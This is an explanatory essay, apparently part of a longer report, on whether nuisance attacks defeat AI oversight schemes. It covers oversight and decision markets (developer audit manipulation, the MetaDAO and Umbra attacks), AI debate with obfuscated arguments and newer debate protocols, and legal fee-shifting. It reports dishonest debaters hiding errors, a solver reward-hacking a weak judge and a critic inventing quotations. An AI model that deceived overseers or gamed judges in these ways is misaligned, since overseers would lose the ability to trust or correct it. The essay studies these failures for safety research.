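Markets for AI oversight are still mostly proposals. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which one language model gives a probability and a second copy of it argues to move that probability as far as possible. The first model's final answers were more accurate than its initial ones on most tests. But the experiments assumed that both sides acted in good faith and did not test deceptive traders.

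*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) studies markets in which AI systems earn money by informing a buyer who knows less. It shows that a simple version rewards half-truths. In its example, one fact raises the buyer's estimate of an event's probability from 10% to 40%, and a second fact would lower it to 20%, so the seller earns more by withholding the second. The paper proposes ways for the buyer to get the missing context, but it calls its current oversight mechanism "imperfect".

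Most of the evidence therefore comes from ordinary prediction markets and from cryptocurrency organizations that let markets decide how to spend their money.

### How an attack can pay the defenders

Suppose informed traders think the audit shares are worth 40 cents, and the developer sells 100,000 of them at 25 cents to hold the price down. If the audit goes ahead, the buyers can expect to gain 15 cents a share, or $15,000, at the developer's expense. That profit gives traders a reason to look for attacks, whereas an auditor on a fixed fee earns nothing extra for answering forty objections.

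The economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea went further in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (2009), arguing that a manipulator can make the price more accurate. They reasoned that other traders profit from a manipulator's losses, so the prospect of manipulation gives them more reason to study the question. Hanson has a stake in the idea, because he proposed the system of government by markets described below and, as CoinDesk (2025) reported, became an adviser to MetaDAO, a project that uses it.

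*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that, according to most research, manipulation need not make prices less accurate. But the paper also measures how much money likely manipulators extracted from one market, so traders can lose money to manipulation even when prices are accurate.

### Small pushes in thin markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested whether traders undo manipulation. They used Manifold, a site where people bet a play currency that they could donate to charity at a rate of 100 units to the dollar. In each of 817 markets, they randomly pushed the price up by 5 percentage points, pushed it down by 5, or left it alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

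The markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down started 10 points apart. The gap shrank to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so more than half of the effect remained.

These markets were thin, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. A third of the effect disappeared within a week in those above the median, compared with 17% in the others. Prices also seemed to recover faster when another forecasting site had the same question, probably because traders had something to compare the price with.

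In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi moved 110 markets by 4 points using a currency that people could exchange for dollars. The average bet was $15.72. Prices seemed to recover faster this time, but some of the effect remained after six days.

The small profit available helps explain why nobody fully corrected the prices. If $15.72 moves a price from 50% to 54%, someone who moves it back can expect to earn about 60 cents. Under Manifold's pricing formula, the reward grows much faster than the error. Undoing a 20-point move in the same market would earn about $17, so small pushes are the most likely to last.

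A sponsor can raise the reward by adding money to the market. In the earlier example, the auditor spent ten hours checking a file, at a cost of $1,000. For a 4-point correction to pay $1,000, the sponsor would have to risk up to about $310,000 on one market. Checking all 200 files would cost less. The sponsor would lose the full amount only if traders became certain of the answer, but a market still looks like an expensive way to correct small errors about a single model.

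An oversight market might recover from manipulation faster than the markets in this experiment, where no decision depended on the prices and traders had little reason to suspect manipulation. But Rasooly and Rozzi bet only once in each market, and they think a real manipulator who bet repeatedly could do better.

### When the market gives the money back

The traders' $15,000 profit in the audit example depends on the audit going ahead. If the developer keeps the price below 30 cents, there is no audit, nobody learns whether the model would have failed, and the regulator has to cancel all the trades. The developer gets its money back, and the traders who were right earn nothing.

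The regulator could make it more costly for the developer to keep the price down by auditing some low-priced models at random. If it audited one in ten, the developer would lose an average of $1,500 on its 100,000 shares even when it succeeded. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites research on randomizing decisions this way. It also cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse one.

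Hanson's system, futarchy, cancels trades in a different pattern. An organization with a tradable token opens two markets on each proposal, PASS and FAIL. The proposal passes if the token's average price is higher in the PASS market, sometimes by a set margin. The organization then cancels all trades in the market for the outcome that did not happen, because nobody can observe the effects of a policy that it did not adopt, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) explains.

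An attacker who wants a bad proposal to pass can buy tokens in the PASS market for more than they are worth. The table compares this attack with the one on the audit market.

| | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Audit market: developer sells shares too cheaply | No audit. The regulator cancels the trades, so the developer loses only interest and the defenders earn nothing. | The audit goes ahead. The developer loses about 15 cents a share and the defenders gain it. |
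| Decision market: attacker overpays for PASS tokens | The proposal passes. The attacker gets what it asked for but loses what it overpaid, which the defenders gain. | The proposal fails. The organization cancels the PASS trades, so the attacker loses only interest and the defenders earn nothing. |

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, gives an example of the second attack. A consultant asks an organization for $1 million for work it does not need. The organization's token would be worth 98 cents if the proposal passed and $1 if it failed. The PASS price has to be 2% higher than the FAIL price for the proposal to pass, so the consultant buys enough tokens to hold the PASS price at $1.02, which is 4 cents more than the token would then be worth. If traders sell 10 million tokens at that price, the consultant overpays by $400,000 but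 still makes $600,000. Traders would have to sell 25 million tokens to eliminate the profit.

Those traders earn their 4 cents only if the proposal passes, meaning their defense has failed. If one of them commits $500,000 for ten days at 8% annual interest, tying up the money costs her about $1,100. She can sell roughly 500,000 tokens, which earns her $20,000 if the proposal passes and nothing if it fails. On profit alone, the trade is worthwhile only if she thinks the proposal has more than about a 5.5% chance of passing.

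If everyone expects a proposal to fail, nobody has much reason to trade against it, and it might pass. A reply to *Votes as buy orders*, another post on the same forum, argues that some of these proposals must therefore succeed. It suggests charging proposers 1% of the money they ask for, or using a preliminary market to filter proposals. People who own a lot of the token have another reason to trade against these proposals, because they want to protect its value, but each would prefer that the others do it.

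Ten days' interest is a small cost, but an audit could take much longer. If a trader in the audit market has to wait six months for the result, tying up $500,000 costs her $20,000 in interest. If shares trade at 29 cents and she thinks they are worth 30, she can expect to make only about $17,000, so she leaves the price alone, which is all the developer needs to avoid the audit. Deposits in dispute games, where the parties to a disagreement stake money, also cost their owners interest.

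### Two attacks on decision markets

MetaDAO, which runs on the Solana blockchain, uses futarchy. Its participants trade in a pass market and a fail market for each proposal instead of voting on it, according to Neodyme's *Security Peer Review*. In February 2024 Ben Hawkins, a Solana Foundation employee acting independently, asked MetaDAO to sell him $50,000 of its META tokens at $33 each. They were trading at $50 to $60, so he stood to gain about $26,000 to $41,000 at other holders' expense.

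CoinDesk's *L'obiettivo è aumentare i numeri* (2024) reports that Hawkins committed just over $250,000 to pushing up the PASS price. He said he wanted to draw attention to MetaDAO, so profit may not have been his main aim. Some opponents bought META elsewhere to sell in the PASS market, but they ran short of money, and one looked for a richer trader to help. The proposal failed.

MetaDAO's founder, Proph3t, later said that Hawkins "spent $250,000 trying to manipulate the markets", according to Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*. But MetaDAO reversed the PASS trades when the proposal failed, so Hawkins should have got back whatever he spent on them. Tying up $250,000 for ten days at 8% a year would have cost him about $550. Proph3t also described traders selling to Hawkins at double the token's value, but they could have kept that profit only if the proposal had passed.

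It is also unclear whether these traders defeated the proposal by themselves. A day before trading ended, the investment firm Pantera offered to buy $50,000 of META at up to $100 per token. Within a day, the market price rose from $85 to more than $1,000, which must have made selling at $33 look much worse. Opponents who had bought META to sell in the PASS market would have got it back, and they may have made far more from the price rise than they could have from opposing Hawkins.

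Traders also turned down Pantera's offer, according to Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government*. They later rejected a $6 million token deal that some community members thought gave investors too big a discount, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*. So traders in these markets can reject a bad price even when nobody is attempting theft.

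The attack on Umbra was an attempted theft. Umbra is a privacy project that raised money through MetaDAO and uses the same kind of markets to control its treasury. On July 31, 2026, somebody submitted a proposal to transfer $1.57 million, effectively the whole treasury, to their own wallet. Blockworks Research's *The Market Said No* estimates that the attacker used about $135,000. The attacker raised the PASS price with a series of small purchases, then pushed the FAIL price down to 26 cents with a $103,600 sale.

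Someone then sold $86,000 of PASS tokens in another trade. Sixty-seven more trades followed within eight minutes, and the PASS price fell back below the FAIL price. The proposal failed, with PASS 17% below FAIL. Trading totaled about $358,000, of which traders other than the attacker accounted for roughly $223,000, though some of that may have been the same money traded more than once.

Blockworks Research says the defenders profited from both overpriced PASS tokens and underpriced FAIL tokens. But the proposal failed, so under the cancellation rule only the FAIL trades could have made money. The attacker's sale of $103,600 of FAIL tokens stood, and the buyers got them at a discount. If the tokens were worth 25% more than the buyers paid, the buyers gained about $26,000 and the attacker lost the same amount, though the newsletter gives no figure for either. Whoever sold $86,000 of PASS tokens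 may have done the most to stop the attack but would have earned nothing from that sale.

These figures come from one crypto research firm, and there seems to be no independent published account. But the trades took place on a public blockchain, so others can check them.

Voting gives defenders even less reason to act. Hypernative, which sells protection against such attacks, reports in *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) that in July 2026 an attacker spent roughly $4 million on the tokens of another organization, Bonk DAO, used them to pass a malicious proposal, and took an estimated $20.5 million. The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* describes an attacker who spent $1,800 on a vote that threatened about $1 million at Moonwell, where a group of emergency keyholders could override the vote.

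### Does the market need a gatekeeper?

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that decision markets need a reviewer who can reject proposals before trading starts, because a proposer can exploit the market in ways that ordinary trading does not fix.

A proposer can deter skeptical traders by being vague. Suppose it asks for $750,000 for a confidential deal that is really worth $150,000. A skeptical trader thinks there is a 60% chance that the deal is bad, in which case selling a million PASS tokens would earn her $26,000, and a 40% chance that it is good, in which case she would lose $60,000. On average she would lose $8,400, so she doesn't trade, even though she thinks the deal is probably bad. A developer seeking approval to deploy a model could deter traders in the same way by keeping its safety plan confidential.

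A proposer can also make a threat. In the post's example, a company asks for a $500,000 grant that is worth $100,000 to the organization, and threatens to withdraw its services if the proposal fails. The threat lowers the FAIL price from $1 to 96.5 cents. The PASS price is 99 cents, so the proposal passes, and the organization pays even though the traders priced both outcomes correctly. A large AI developer could similarly threaten to stop fixing its older models unless the market approves its new one.

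The post also describes a proposer who asks for $300,000 for work that would cost $180,000, under terms that make delivery optional. If opponents sell only 4 million PASS tokens at 3 cents above their value, propping up the price costs $120,000, so the proposer does that instead of the work. If they sell 10 million, propping up the price would cost $300,000, so the proposer delivers the work.

A reviewer could reject all three proposals, but could also block good ones and let its own bad ones through. The post acknowledges this and suggests ways to rely less on the reviewer. People who don't own the token could bet against a proposal, which would bring in more money to oppose it. The organization could make some decisions at random and let those trades stand, so that prices reflect what a proposal would do rather than which proposals tend to pass. Random decisions are reasonable for audits,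 where the worst result is a wasted inspection, but a regulator could hardly approve a dangerous model at random.

One commenter thought the problem was more theoretical than practical. Passing a proposal to extract 1% or 2% of an organization's value would show that others could do the same, so traders might value the token 5–10% lower if it passed. That would make the proposal much harder to pass. The post's author agreed that this could give some protection but said that passing one bad proposal might reveal a weakness without making it worse. Many owners also value their tokens well above the market price, so they might not sell even if they expected a 10% loss.

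The Umbra case supports the reply on outright theft, since the proposal was so obviously bad that traders had little doubt about which way to bet. It is weaker evidence about the subtler proposals that worry the post's author, and Hawkins's discount is a closer test of those. *Proposal 8*, by Hawkins and 0xNallok, put the number of META tokens in circulation at 14,530 that month, so the discount was worth about 4% of their total value. Traders rejected the discount too, but possibly with Pantera's help.

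AI oversight probably needs some kind of gatekeeper, and the regulator that runs the market is the obvious candidate. But a developer could then object to each rejection, and the regulator would have to answer the objections itself, without any traders who could profit by helping.

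## In AI debate, can a false argument cost more to refute than to make?

A false argument can take more work to refute than to make if it is long and neither side can tell where its error is. In AI debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and a weaker judge, a person or a smaller model, decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot check without help.

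*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. A second system objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function, the second disputes a step that calls a library, and they end up disagreeing over which version of the library is installed. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code. Blockchain dispute games narrow a disagreement in much the same way, by repeatedly halving the part of the computation in dispute.

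According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), if debate can settle a problem at all, the number of bits of the transcript that the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The debaters may have to do far more work than the judge. The 2018 paper proved that a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems, but only if both debaters play optimally. An optimal debater finds any flaw in its opponent's argument, however much computation that takes, and real AI systems cannot do that.

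### An error that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Such an argument, called an obfuscated argument, has many plausible steps, at least one of them false, and finding the false step takes more computation than either debater has. Even if both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, the honest one "can do no better than random guessing" about which step is false, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

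Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw. A judge who checks ten steps at random finds the flaw 1% of the time, and would have to check 500 for an even chance of finding it.

Factoring gives a cleaner example. A quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and assert that each range contains no factor. The honest debater would have to factor the number to say which assertion is false, and no publicly known method does that quickly on an ordinary computer. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work, because a judge could learn that testing is easy and factoring is hard. The physics arguments worried them more, because they found no feature that reliably distinguished obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

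Honest arguments can be long and fragile too. Two examples had about thirty claims each, with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If an argument needs sixty independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 55%.

A dishonest debater can attack a sound argument by saying that it must contain an error somewhere. This takes almost no effort to say, but the other side may have to defend every step in response. Debaters can win with such vague objections if the judge rejects any argument that might contain an error, but if the judge instead accepts any argument in which nobody has found one, they can win by obfuscating the errors in their own arguments.

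### How it differs from a nuisance suit

An obfuscated argument meets the three conditions for a nuisance attack, because it takes few resources to make, wins if nobody answers it, and takes far more resources to refute. The resource is computation rather than money. The dishonest debater wants to win, or at least to force a draw, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, whereas someone who files a nuisance suit wants a settlement.

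An honest debater may be unable to refute an obfuscated argument with the resources it has, and so risks losing everything at stake, whereas Rosenberg and Shavell's defendant could always defeat a weak claim by spending $200. When the honest debater fails, the judge also gets the answer wrong. The FDA, by contrast, could still reject ViroPharma's petitions, even though answering them took work.

Training rewards a debater for winning, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this may lead it to obfuscate even if nobody intends that, since obfuscation arose without prompting in the human experiments.

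One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed such a protocol, called doubly-efficient debate, and proved that an honest debater can win it with a reasonable amount of computation. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person can check may be far too long to write, even when the AI system's own reasoning was short. In the programming example, the first system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Debaters can avoid writing all of this out by examining only part of the argument, but that makes obfuscation possible again.

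### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a different solution in 2025, in which the honest side no longer has to find the error. One debater, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, only states probabilities. It works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few subclaims that together settle it.
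3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the one claim that is left.

Each round's payoff depends on the gap between the estimator's probability for the current claim and the probability implied by its new estimates for the subclaims. The prover gains the size of the gap, and the estimator loses it, if the prover correctly predicted the gap's direction; otherwise the prover loses that amount. In the last comparison, the person's judgment replaces the implied probability. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so an estimator that lies early loses more when the lie is exposed than it gained before. The prover also gets a small opening reward, which is larger the more the estimator's first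 probability agrees with the prover's answer.

This removes the advantage of obfuscation. Suppose the 1,000 steps are arranged as three rounds of ten subclaims each, and the estimator has determined that the conclusion is false but not where the error is. It gives the conclusion a probability of zero and each of the ten groups a 90% chance of being sound, with exactly one group unsound. Whichever group the prover picks, the estimator gives its ten parts 99% each, and in the next round it gives single steps 99.9% each. These probabilities are consistent with one another and correct on average. A prover that has not located the error gains nothing by betting against them and gets no opening reward, so the estimator wins without finding the error.

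### The stability assumption

A dishonest estimator could state the same probabilities when all 1,000 steps are sound. The honest prover would then gain only in the last round, when the person confirms a step that the estimator had put at 99.9%. That gain is 0.001, where the largest possible final payoff is 1. The overseer would need on the order of a thousand debates to tell this case from the obfuscated one, where the payoff is zero.

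The protocol deals with this by accepting only stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a small probability p of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρp of being wrong. When ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most published studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

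If the overseer sets the protocol for a ρ of 4 and three rounds, an honest prover with a stable argument can expect at least 1/4⁴, or about 0.004. The prover with the fragile but true argument gets 0.001, so the protocol in effect rejects that argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this by saying that people should distrust an argument that depends precisely on many fuzzy judgments. That is reasonable for evidence about a drug, but not for a mathematical proof, where every step has to be right. They suggest sending mathematical subclaims to a program that checks proofs.

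Buhl and colleagues' main theorem shows that an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument gets an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over *d* rounds, however powerful the estimator is. It also shows that, for any prover, some estimator can limit the average payoff to roughly that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, so lying gives it no advantage. This second result does not require stability, so they treat instability as a loss of usefulness rather than safety, since the protocol fails to give an answer instead of giving a false one.

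The honest estimator's work need not grow exponentially with the size of the problem, which was the danger with obfuscated arguments. But the effort that the paper calls "comparable" to the prover's can still be far greater. The bound on the estimator's work includes the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor alone allows about 1,500 times the prover's work with three subclaims, and more than ten billion times with ten. A trained model might need much less, but the theorem does not guarantee that the estimator's work will be close to the prover's.

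The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Its method of constructing one requires the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The estimator must also be able to draw on the prover's abilities, and the guarantee no longer applies if the prover is a much stronger model. The result holds on average over many questions, so the prover could still get away with a lie on some of them. The original version of the theorem contained an error, which three new coauthors found and fixed by changing the definition of stability.

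### A guarantee for every question

In October 2026 the same three and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The first debater breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater checks how easily errors could overturn the conclusion. If the argument is too sensitive to errors, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random and the debaters repeat the process on it. A person judges the last subclaim.

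The measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, equals ρ. It is the smallest possible sum of weights, one for each subclaim, such that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1.

Suppose a debater claims that 66 of 99 papers support its conclusion. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so each gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 support it, one error is enough to overturn the majority, and ρ is 50.

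The second debater picks subclaims in proportion to these weights. If the conclusion in the first case is false, a paper picked at random from the 66 has at least a 26% chance of being false. Over *d* rounds, the chance of exposing a false conclusion is at least 1/ρ^*d*, and the overseer can raise that chance by repeating the debate. The table gives the numbers for three rounds.

| Highest ρ allowed | Chance that one debate exposes a false claim | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
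|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 23 |
| 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

Each debate needs one human judgment. With 99 subclaims at every step, a complete check would take almost a million judgments, far more than the 191 needed for debate. With ten subclaims that must all be true, checking all 1,000 steps would take fewer judgments than debate.

The second debater never has to find the false subclaim. The work of defense shifts to the human judge, and the overseer can limit that work in advance by choosing ρ and the number of rounds. A lower limit on ρ saves human time but rejects more true arguments. An honest debater whose only argument is too fragile loses at once, even if every step is correct.

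This guarantee holds for each question separately. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever its opponent does. This should make training easier than in prover-estimator debate, where the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step, a protocol needs at least 0.9 × ρ^*d* human judgments to be right 95% of the time. For the 1,000-step argument, that is 900 judgments, so no change to the rules of debate would let a judge with time for only ten reach that accuracy. The proof assumes that a protocol can ask a person questions but cannot examine how the person arrives at the answers, and that the final questions are all different.

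Removing the second debater does not avoid the problem. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful. They design protocols in which a single system proves its answer to the judge with few human judgments, provided the answer would stay the same if a small fraction of those judgments were wrong. These protocols again leave out arguments that a single error can overturn, unless the human judgments follow a simple mathematical pattern.

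### Winning honestly with another aim

Even if honesty is the best way to win, a debater may have many honest ways to win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater that must show a bridge is unsafe. It can choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. The reward for winning is the same either way, so even a slight interest in blaming the maintenance crew could decide which evidence the judge sees.

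They analyze this mathematically for the 2024 protocol, in which a debater reports a probability in each round and the opponent can dispute it. A small bias in every report hardly changes the debater's chance of winning, but the information these biases convey about the second subject adds up over many rounds.

The proposed remedy lets the opponent also dispute a persistent bias in one direction over a window of recent rounds. A debater with a large enough bias would then win at most one time in 150. An honest debater with a correct claim would win at least 60% of the time, slightly less than the two-thirds guaranteed without the extra check. The verifier must do more work, and detecting a bias half as large takes a window four times as long.

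Holland and colleagues study what a debater reveals, not how much work it takes to check. A debater could plausibly use the same freedom to choose the true argument that takes the most work to verify. The rival in the earlier example did this by splitting one sound finding into thirty reports. A rule that rewards only correct verdicts would not discourage this tactic.

### What researchers have tried on real models

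The results on prover-estimator debate, the October protocol and hidden aims are theorems. Nobody seems to have trained a model with either new protocol, and experiments have used simpler debates.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model to solve math problems while a second copy criticized its solutions and a weaker model judged them. Without the critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its accuracy fell as training went on. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and then held up. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the solver was trained on the correct answers.

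In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. A limit of 150 words or less stopped this, but it also left an honest critic less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to bluff, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy to nearly its level with the stronger judge, but added a turn to every debate.

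An extra turn does not always help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested code and logic problems without training the models, and found that replies to the critic made no measurable difference. A single critique gave most of the benefit, provided the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critique. Neither experiment tested an argument with hundreds of steps and one hidden flaw, so they give little evidence about obfuscation.

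Both new protocols also assume that the person who judges the last claim is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate on an unfamiliar scientific topic and 57.6% afterward. They judged whole debates, which is probably harder than checking one narrow claim, but a dishonest debater could steer toward the claims that people tend to get wrong. Combining several people's weighted votes raised accuracy to 65.3%. An overseer who did the same would need several people for each of the 191 judgments in the table.

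## Does making the loser pay the winner's costs deter nuisance attacks?

In theory, making the loser pay the winner's costs deters an attacker who would drop the claim as soon as the defender answered it, provided the defender can collect the money. It does much less to deter an attacker who is anonymous, has no money to lose, or gains more from wasting the defender's time than that time is worth.

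Fee-shifting rules make the losing side pay some or all of the winner's costs. Most Western legal systems have them, while in the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers. Economists call the first approach the English rule and the second the American rule.

### Why a free defense defeats a weak claim

In Rosenberg and Shavell's example, a plaintiff with a 1% chance of winning $1,000 could get a settlement of up to $200 because a defense would cost the defendant that much. Under the English rule, however, the loser pays the winner's costs, and dropping the case counts as losing. If the defendant spends the $200 and the plaintiff then drops the case, he owes her the $200. Her defense would then cost her nothing, so she refuses any settlement demand. If he went to trial, his expected award would be $10, but he would have a 99% chance of paying both sides' costs of $300, an expected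 loss of $297. Foreseeing this, he never files.

In the notation used earlier, a plaintiff is willing to go to trial under the English rule only if pw is at least (1 − p)(a + b). Rosenberg and Shavell prove that an unwilling plaintiff never files. A willing plaintiff can settle for the smaller of w and p(a + b + w).

Under the American rule, a plaintiff is willing to go to trial if pw is more than a. The English rule makes him less willing when his expected costs under it, (1 − p)(a + b), are more than a, which simplifies to p < b/(a + b). If the defense costs $200 and the plaintiff's trial cost is $100, the threshold is $200/$300, or about 67%, so even a plaintiff with a 60% chance of winning becomes less willing to go to trial.

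The table applies these formulas to several claims, each with a defense cost of $200.

| Plaintiff's claim | Plaintiff's trial cost | Largest settlement, each side pays its own costs | Largest settlement, loser pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of $1,000 | $100 | $200 | None, does not file |
| 40% chance of $300 | $100 | $300 | None, does not file |
| 40% chance of $1,000 | $100 | $600 | $520 |
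| 70% chance of $1,000 | $100 | $900 | $910 |
| 70% chance of $300 | $250 | $200 | $300 |

The English rule helps the plaintiff with a good claim that is expensive to prove, who can now settle for the full $300. But it also deters the plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning $300, who may be sincere.

Rosenberg and Shavell do not consider their result a sufficient reason to recommend the English rule. The rule changes people's willingness to bring every kind of claim, not just very weak or very strong ones, and it might increase the total amount of litigation.

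The result also depends on the defendant recovering nearly all her costs. According to *Indemnity of Legal Fees* (Katz, 1998), courts in countries with the English rule often award less than lawyers charge. If the defendant recovers only $140 of her $200, the defense still costs her $60, and she would pay up to that much to avoid it. With a filing cost of $25, the nuisance suit is profitable again. It stops being profitable only if she recovers at least $175.

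The defendant must also know that the claim is weak. Katz notes that the English rule may do little against frivolous suits that nobody can identify without a trial, because a defendant who fears losing can't count on recovering her costs.

### Costlier disputes

Fee-shifting also changes how people fight the disputes that remain. If both sides think the plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning, an extra dollar of legal work costs the plaintiff only 10 cents on average, because there is a 90% chance that the defendant will have to pay for it. An extra dollar of the defendant's own legal work costs the defendant 90 cents on average. The rule therefore encourages both sides to spend more, especially the side more likely to win. In an earlier simulation based on US court data, Katz estimated that switching to the English rule would raise spending per case by about 125%.

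Making the loser pay may also make it harder for overconfident parties to settle. Suppose $1,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides $300 in total. Under the American rule, they can settle as long as the plaintiff's estimate of his chances is no more than 30 percentage points above the defendant's. Under the English rule, the limit is about 23 points ($300/$1,300), because each side expects the other to pay for the trial. But fear of a large bill makes cautious people more willing to settle, and Katz concludes that theory alone cannot determine whether settlements become more or less common.

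### Charging only for the worst claims

A narrower rule could make challengers pay only when they lose badly. Lucian Bebchuk and Howard Chang modeled such a rule in 1996 and found that, with a well-chosen threshold, it can encourage sound suits and discourage frivolous ones better than either the English or the American rule. As Katz explains, someone who loses by a wide margin is less likely to have believed in the case from the start.

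Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest objection to an audit fails 60% of the time and fails badly 10% of the time, while a baseless one fails 99% of the time and fails badly 90% of the time. If answering an objection costs $1,000, ordinary fee-shifting would charge the honest objector $600 on average and the attacker $990. Charging only for bad failures would reduce the honest objector's average to $100 but the attacker's only to $900.

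It is hard to decide which challenges fail badly enough that the loser should pay. Federal Rule 11 lets US judges penalize people who file frivolous court papers. In 1985 Rosenberg and Shavell wrote that judges were reluctant to use it, because a plaintiff can almost always find an arguably reasonable basis for a suit. A language model could probably supply one for most objections to an audit. Katz adds that litigants put a lot of effort into arguing over Rule 11 penalties, so the defender may have to win a second dispute to recover the costs of the first.

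The penalty for a frivolous claim also need not equal the winner's costs. Katz, citing Polinsky and Rubinfeld's *Sanctioning Frivolous Suits* (1993), argues that a rule can work better if the loser's payment differs from the winner's award. For example, a developer might pay $3,000 for a baseless objection, with $1,000 going to the auditor and the rest to a public fund. This would deter attackers who expect to escape payment most of the time, but an honest developer penalized by mistake would lose three times as much.

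### Florida's experiment

The best evidence on the loser-pays rule, also called the English rule, comes from Florida, which applied it to medical malpractice cases from 1980 to 1985. Doctors had pushed for the law, but by 1985 they wanted it repealed, after a doctor faced a multimillion-dollar bill for a plaintiff's lawyers.

Two pairs of economists have compared insurers' records of claims under the two rules. The table gives the main figures from Hughes and Snyder's *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* (1995) and an earlier article of theirs, and from Helland and Yoon's *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes* (2014).

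| | Each side pays: Hughes and Snyder | Loser pays: Hughes and Snyder | Each side pays: Helland and Yoon | Loser pays: Helland and Yoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that plaintiffs dropped | 43.5% | 53.9% | 35.6% | 32.9% |
| Remaining claims that settled | 81.1% | 87.6% | 79.4% | 74.2% |
| Trials that plaintiffs won | 11.4% | 21.6% | 17.1% | 25.2% |

Hughes and Snyder found that plaintiffs won more often at trial under the English rule, where the loser pays the winner's costs, and so did Helland and Yoon. But Hughes and Snyder found that plaintiffs dropped more claims under the rule, while Helland and Yoon found that they dropped fewer. Helland and Yoon counted only claims that had reached court, which explains some of the difference. When they used roughly the same period and kinds of claims as Hughes and Snyder, they still found that plaintiffs dropped fewer claims under the English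 rule, 49.6% compared with 57.7% without it.

Payments to plaintiffs also rose. The English rule may have changed which cases went to trial, so comparing awards directly would be misleading. Helland and Yoon estimated that about a fifth of the trials under the English rule would otherwise have settled, and they tested both the assumption that these cases had the highest awards and the assumption that they had the lowest. Even under the assumption that gave the smaller increase, the median award was about $335,000 in 2011 dollars, compared with $225,000 under the American rule. The average settlement rose to $321,000 from at most $268,000. Helland and Yoon found no clear increase in defense costs, whereas Hughes and Snyder had found a significant one.

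Payments may have been higher because weak claims disappeared or, as Hughes and Snyder acknowledge, because people with small but sound claims could no longer afford the risk. Rosenberg and Shavell's theory predicts that the main effect is on claims people never make, which neither pair of researchers could observe. Florida therefore offers only indirect evidence about nuisance suits.

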